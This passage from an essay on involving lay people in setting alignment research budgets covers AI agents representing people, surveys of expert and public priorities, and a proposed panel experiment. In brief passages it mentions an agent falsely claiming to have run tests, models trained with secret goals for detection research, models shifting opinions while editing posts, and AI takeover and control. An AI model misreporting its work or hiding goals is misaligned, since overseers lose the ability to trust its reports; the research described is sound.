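A separate experiment with simulated people covered 5,947 discussions. Agents shifted the budget further towards their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Someone who wrote better instructions could therefore get a larger share of a research budget. A funder could give everyone the same model and limit the length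 of messages, but some people would still explain their wishes better in the interview.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss information that companies can't share with the public. This might solve the standing panel's confidentiality problem, but they did not test it. Because people wouldn't be allowed to see the documents, they also couldn't check whether their agents had argued well about them.

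### When AI systems speak for the public about AI

Using AI systems to represent the public is a particular problem when the subject is AI, because the systems may be biased towards it. A company might, for example, use its own model to find out whether people want more research on that model's faults. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that AI appeared in most of the models' lists of recommendations on careers, study and investment. The models also predicted salaries about 10% higher when a job's title was changed to an AI-related one and every other detail stayed the same.

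Models can also make the public sound less enthusiastic than it is. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four models descriptions of 12,583 Europeans and asked them to predict each person's answers to a survey about AI. All four underestimated how favourable people were towards uses of AI at work, such as recruitment and monitoring, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The correlation between the predicted and real answers was only 0.29 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. Since the errors can go in either direction, a funder can't simply adjust for a known bias.

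Simulated respondents can also make members of a group seem more alike than they are. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that this may reinforce stereotypes. A lay panel is most useful when someone says something unexpected, and a model that predicts a typical warehouse worker's answer might miss it.

Even an AI system that only edits people's words can change their message. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models instructed to improve people's posts while preserving the meaning still shifted the opinions in them on every topic tested. The shifts tended to match opinions the models themselves expressed, although the correlation was moderate.

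Consent is a stronger objection to simulation than any of these errors, because even a perfect prediction of people's views doesn't give them a part in the decision. An agent that interviews a real person is easier to defend, particularly if the person can read what it said and withdraw it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. AI systems could translate and sort thousands of survey answers or explain a proposal in simpler language, while people check the results and cast the votes. If a funder lets agents vote, it should put some of the same decisions to a human panel and publish the differences.

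### An experiment with matched panels

Shepherd and colleagues found 83 studies of how funders review health research proposals, but only three were randomised. An alignment funder could measure the effect of lay members much more reliably by asking several panels, some with lay members and some without, to score the same proposals.

The experiment would have to allow for luck, because panels disagree even when their members have similar backgrounds. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers. The acceptance rate was also about 23%, so each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees differed this much without any patients, so the 12 newcomers among the 25 proposals in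 PCORI's first round may not show a large effect of patient involvement. Conference papers are not grant proposals, but the comparison shows why an experiment with a single mixed panel would prove very little.

The funder could recruit 60 researchers and 12 lay people and assign them by lot to eight panels of nine. Four panels would contain only researchers, and the other four would have six researchers and three lay members. Every panel would review the same 100 short proposals. Members would score them privately, discuss them and score them again, and each panel would name the 23 it wanted to fund. Comparing the two sets of scores would show whether lay members had changed other members' minds as well as casting their own votes.

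If panels disagreed as often as the NeurIPS committees, two panels of the same type would differ on 11 or 12 of their 23 choices. If a mixed panel and a researchers-only panel differed on 15, on average, the extra three or four would be an estimate of the effect of replacing three researchers with three lay people. Some of that effect might come from including outsiders of any kind, which the funder could test by adding panels with three researchers from unrelated fields in place of the lay people.

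Six panels would be too few. To check whether a result could be luck, the funder would look at every way of dividing the panels into two equal groups and count how many produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Six panels can be divided in only ten ways, so luck alone would produce even the clearest possible result one time in ten. Eight panels can be divided in 35 ways, which reduces that chance to about 3%. Finding 60 researchers would be difficult in such a small field, so the funder might have to invite some from neighbouring subjects such as computer security.

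The experiment would not measure how lay people influence which proposals researchers write. The funder could study this too by inviting half of the proposals through an ordinary call and half through a call based on a list ranked by lay people.

To test whether the mixed panels choose better projects, and not just different ones, the funder could randomly pick ten projects that only the mixed panels favoured and ten that only the researchers-only panels favoured, and pay for all 20. Two or three years later, researchers and lay people would judge what each project had achieved, without knowing which panels had favoured it.

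## What lay participation would probably change in alignment research

No funder seems to have given lay people a say over an alignment budget, so any description of the likely effects is a forecast. The best clues are the differences between what experts want studied and what worries the public. Where the two groups agree, lay participation would change little.

### What experts list

The broadest list of experts' priorities is the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the latest edition, which followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They came from AI companies, universities, government safety institutes and civil society groups. The steering committee of 14 included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The list has four main headings:

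- risk assessment, or finding out how likely and how severe a harm is
- development, or building systems that behave as intended
- control, or monitoring systems in use and stepping in when they misbehave
- societal resilience, or preparing society for failures and misuse that nobody prevented

The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), had only the first three headings and treated resilience as a small part of control. The contributors later gave resilience its own heading because a growing number of incidents convinced them that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

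A summary for policymakers in the 2026 edition covers mental health and child safety as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It recommends trials of chatbots' effects on mental health that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. Experts therefore took up some of the public's concerns without a lay vote. A panel that asked for research on chatbots and delusions could easily get credit for work that researchers already wanted to do. But the summary doesn't specify a division of funding, so a panel could still affect how much each topic receives.

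In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate technical research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. They ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages. The table shows the top four areas and one that experts considered important but hard to make progress on.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
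|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

Theoretical work on how models learn ranked near the bottom. The ranking is a rough guide, since only three people rated the importance of the top area. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had published on the listed topics and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew, so many respondents were probably judging their own field. The survey also defined importance as reducing the risk of harms that would kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion, and it left out research on social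 factors, so dependence on chatbots was unlikely to score well.

Other experts have ranked risks instead of research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could change their ratings. The most severe of the 24 risks, in their view, were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. They estimated that if organisations carried on as they were, there was a 21.5% chance that by 2030 dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

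Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most, perhaps because the severity scale missed something they cared about. Experts' priorities, like the public's, depend on how researchers ask about them.

### What the public worries about

Surveys in which the public and AI experts answer the same questions are the most useful for a forecast. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares the 2024 survey responses of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. The table gives the percentage of each group who were extremely or very concerned.

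| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives people inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| People lose human connection | 57% | 37% |
| AI eliminates jobs | 56% | 25% |
| AI systems are biased | 55% | 55% |

Lay people would probably add little pressure for work on accuracy or bias, because experts were at least as worried about these problems as they were. The two groups differed much more over jobs and relationships. Among the experts, women were far more worried than men about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information, so a funder could change some of its priorities just by recruiting different experts.

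Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible effects of AI. The experts generally considered these effects more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether an effect was good overall. The two groups agreed fairly closely about criminal uses of AI and medical diagnosis, but not about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what AI should be allowed to do, which technical knowledge alone can't settle.

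A more recent poll suggests broad support for one of alignment's main aims. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. However, respondents did not have to choose between the two aims, as they would if they were setting a research budget.

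### Why a list of worries is not a research agenda

Suppose a lay panel's first priority is "AI should not lie to me". At least three kinds of project could claim its support:

- **Honesty tests.** Researchers check that a model knows a fact, then give it a reason to deny the fact, such as a sales target, and count how often it does.
- **Work on detecting hidden aims.** One team trains a model to pursue a secret goal, and another team tries to discover the goal from the model's behaviour and internal computations.
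- **Better statements of uncertainty.** Researchers train a model so that when it says it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time.

These projects would help different people. A lawyer who cited a case that a chatbot had made up needed the chatbot to say it was unsure. A programmer whose agent claimed to have run tests that it had skipped needed an honest agent. Someone who fears that AI systems will one day turn on their developers may care most about hidden aims. All three might vote for the same one-sentence priority, and a funder could pay for whichever project it already preferred. British childhood cancer research had the same problem, since every study matched some priority on the patients' list.

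Even when a worry is stated precisely, a funder still needs to know whether research would help and whether someone is already paying for it. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, controlling access to models was among the most important areas, but it ranked far lower once tractability was taken into account. The Singapore contributors considered the science of preventing AI-made child abuse images comparatively mature, and thought the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards. If a panel ranked child safety first, funding more research might therefore be the wrong response.

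A funder can get a more useful answer by asking people what went wrong and what they would want to happen instead. Researchers could then propose several projects for that problem, and the panel could choose between them. This would make it clear that the lawyer, the programmer and the person worried about hidden aims don't agree.

### What would probably gain, stay or lose

The forecasts below are inferences from these surveys and the medical evidence. They assume that an alignment funder reserves 20% of its budget for questions ranked by a balanced lay panel, while researchers choose the methods and control the rest of the budget. If the funder only published the panel's list, most of the changes would probably be too small to notice. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each forecast is to be right.

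| Subject | Probable effect on its share of the budget | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in daily use, such as one-sided advice | Rises | 85% |
| Dependence on chatbots | Rises | 75% |
| Accountability, such as tracing who authorised an agent's action | Rises | 60% |
| Monitoring and control of AI agents | Stays about the same or rises | 80% |
| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Stays about the same | 65% |
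| Theory with no visible user | Falls | 65% |

The most likely change is more research on failures in daily use, because lay people know about these failures and can describe them. There is room for this work because much corporate research focuses on models before release. Some of the increase would happen without lay participation, since the Singapore contributors already want more research on chatbots that reinforce harmful beliefs.

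Dependence on chatbots might be the clearest example of lay people changing the agenda. It was prominent in the public's answers in 2023 and 2025, but Saeri and colleagues' experts put overreliance near the bottom for severity. Users may also notice the problem early. Researchers who analysed a Reddit forum about ChatGPT found a sharp rise in discussion of attachment and emotional dependence almost six months before journalists reported on it. Alignment researchers could study whether training a chatbot to win users' approval also makes it encourage overreliance. Other questions about dependence belong to psychology, so an alignment funder might reject them.

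The forecast for accountability is less certain because much of what people want would need laws or better enforcement. In Pew Research Center's survey, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. Research could still help outsiders check what a company or its agents have done, for example by developing records of an agent's actions that neither the agent nor the company can alter without detection.

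Job losses worry the public more than most of these problems, but alignment funding would probably do little to prevent them. An AI system can put people out of work while doing exactly what its owner intended, so better alignment would not protect them. The organisers would probably exclude the subject, much as the type 1 diabetes partnership excluded questions that were not about treatment. If they did, they should tell participants before asking for their priorities. Including jobs would divert some of the money from alignment.

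Lay participation seems unlikely to reduce work on monitoring AI agents, because experts rank it highly and most of the public wants humans to stay in control. Tests of whether AI models can help with weapons and cyberattacks also have experts' support, and their purpose is easy to explain. But their share of the agenda could fall slightly if the panel assumes that governments or companies are already paying for them.

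Theoretical research is more likely to lose support. British medical partnerships hardly ever asked for basic research. A panel might see little point in a mathematical study of when a model trained on one set of tasks will behave the same way on another, even if the result later improved safety tests. Work on predicting which abilities will appear as models grow, which the experts favoured most, might also be neglected because nobody would complain if it were missing. But the experts also ranked theoretical work low, so lay people would be reinforcing an existing preference. The votes in the American breast cancer programme also suggest that lay reviewers would not reject everything technical.

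Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, could gain or lose priority. Looking inside a model to see whether it is lying is an appealing idea, but many of the experiments that lead up to it would seem obscure. The panel's view would probably depend a lot on how researchers explained the work.

The total change would be modest. In the earlier example of a £10 million budget, lay people redirected one grant in eight.

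### Would rare disasters lose money?

Advocates of work on catastrophic risks may worry that lay people will spend the money on familiar problems. Some evidence supports this worry. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts and the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions, said 70%. The public said 35%.

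If people set their priorities in proportion to these estimates, the public would give such disasters a little over half the weight that experts would (35 / 62 = 0.56). The researchers reweighted the public's answers to represent the country, but most of the public members had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and less engaged people might answer differently. The event in the question is also far smaller than a takeover by AI systems, so the gap could be wider or narrower for the worst outcomes.

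Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about threats to humanity's existence. Headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about those risks without reducing concern about present harms, according to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise found little evidence that discussing existential risk had drawn attention away from current problems.

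These results are only partly reassuring, because a person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a funder who spends more on one has less left for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats the effect on funding and institutions' priorities as an open question.

The support for human control in Labow's poll is the strongest evidence on the other side. But "human control" could mean preventing an AI takeover or having a person check a loan decision, so the answer has the same weakness as "AI should not lie to me". Experts disagree about catastrophe too. When Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest put the chance lower.

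The public seems to take catastrophic risks seriously but to consider them less likely than experts do, and to feel more strongly about present harms. A lay panel would therefore probably spend a smaller share of its money on catastrophic risks than researchers would. This is also an inference, with about 70% confidence.

Reserving only part of the budget for the panel limits how much funding its choices could take from work on catastrophic risks. Suppose researchers would spend half of a £10 million budget on these risks. If they still spent half of the £8 million they controlled, and the panel spent a quarter of its £2 million, the total would fall from £5 million to £4.5 million, or to £4 million if the panel spent nothing on them. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years might find any such cut unacceptable, while someone who thinks researchers have neglected present harms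 would see it as a correction.

A funder could reduce the gap by showing the panel what experts forecast and why, including experts who think catastrophe is unlikely. It should measure the effect carefully. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people at a Harvard talk on existential risk, acknowledges that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates afterwards. Asking panel members again in private a month later would better show whether they had really changed their minds.

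### The news and organised groups

Public opinion about AI can change quickly. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from about four in ten in 2022 to about half in 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes loss of human control, once associated with science fiction, as an increasingly pressing concern. A panel that met just after an AI agent broke into a government website might choose very different research from one that met after a teenager's suicide.

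Experts respond to the news too. The Singapore contributors changed their main headings within 13 months, partly because of recent incidents. Such changes can be sensible, since an incident may reveal a danger that nobody had noticed. But a research project may take years, and a team that loses its funding whenever the headlines change will finish very little. The funder could promise each chosen subject three years of support and ask the panel to reconsider the list only after that.

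Organised groups could have a more lasting influence. A union, a patient group or a campaign against AI could ask its members to answer an open survey, and an AI company could encourage its most satisfied customers to do the same. AI agents would make it easy to submit thousands of different answers. Critics of the Dutch National Research Agenda suspected scientists of promoting their own subjects, and the experts who rated their own fields for O'Brien and colleagues may have unintentionally done the same.

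Choosing participants by lot makes it much harder for organised groups to capture the panel, though they can still influence it through witnesses and written material. Excluding these groups completely would also lose useful knowledge. Organised AIDS activists, for example, improved drug trials because they had spent years learning about them. A funder could let such groups propose questions and give evidence, require them to disclose their funding, and leave the ranking to people chosen by lot.
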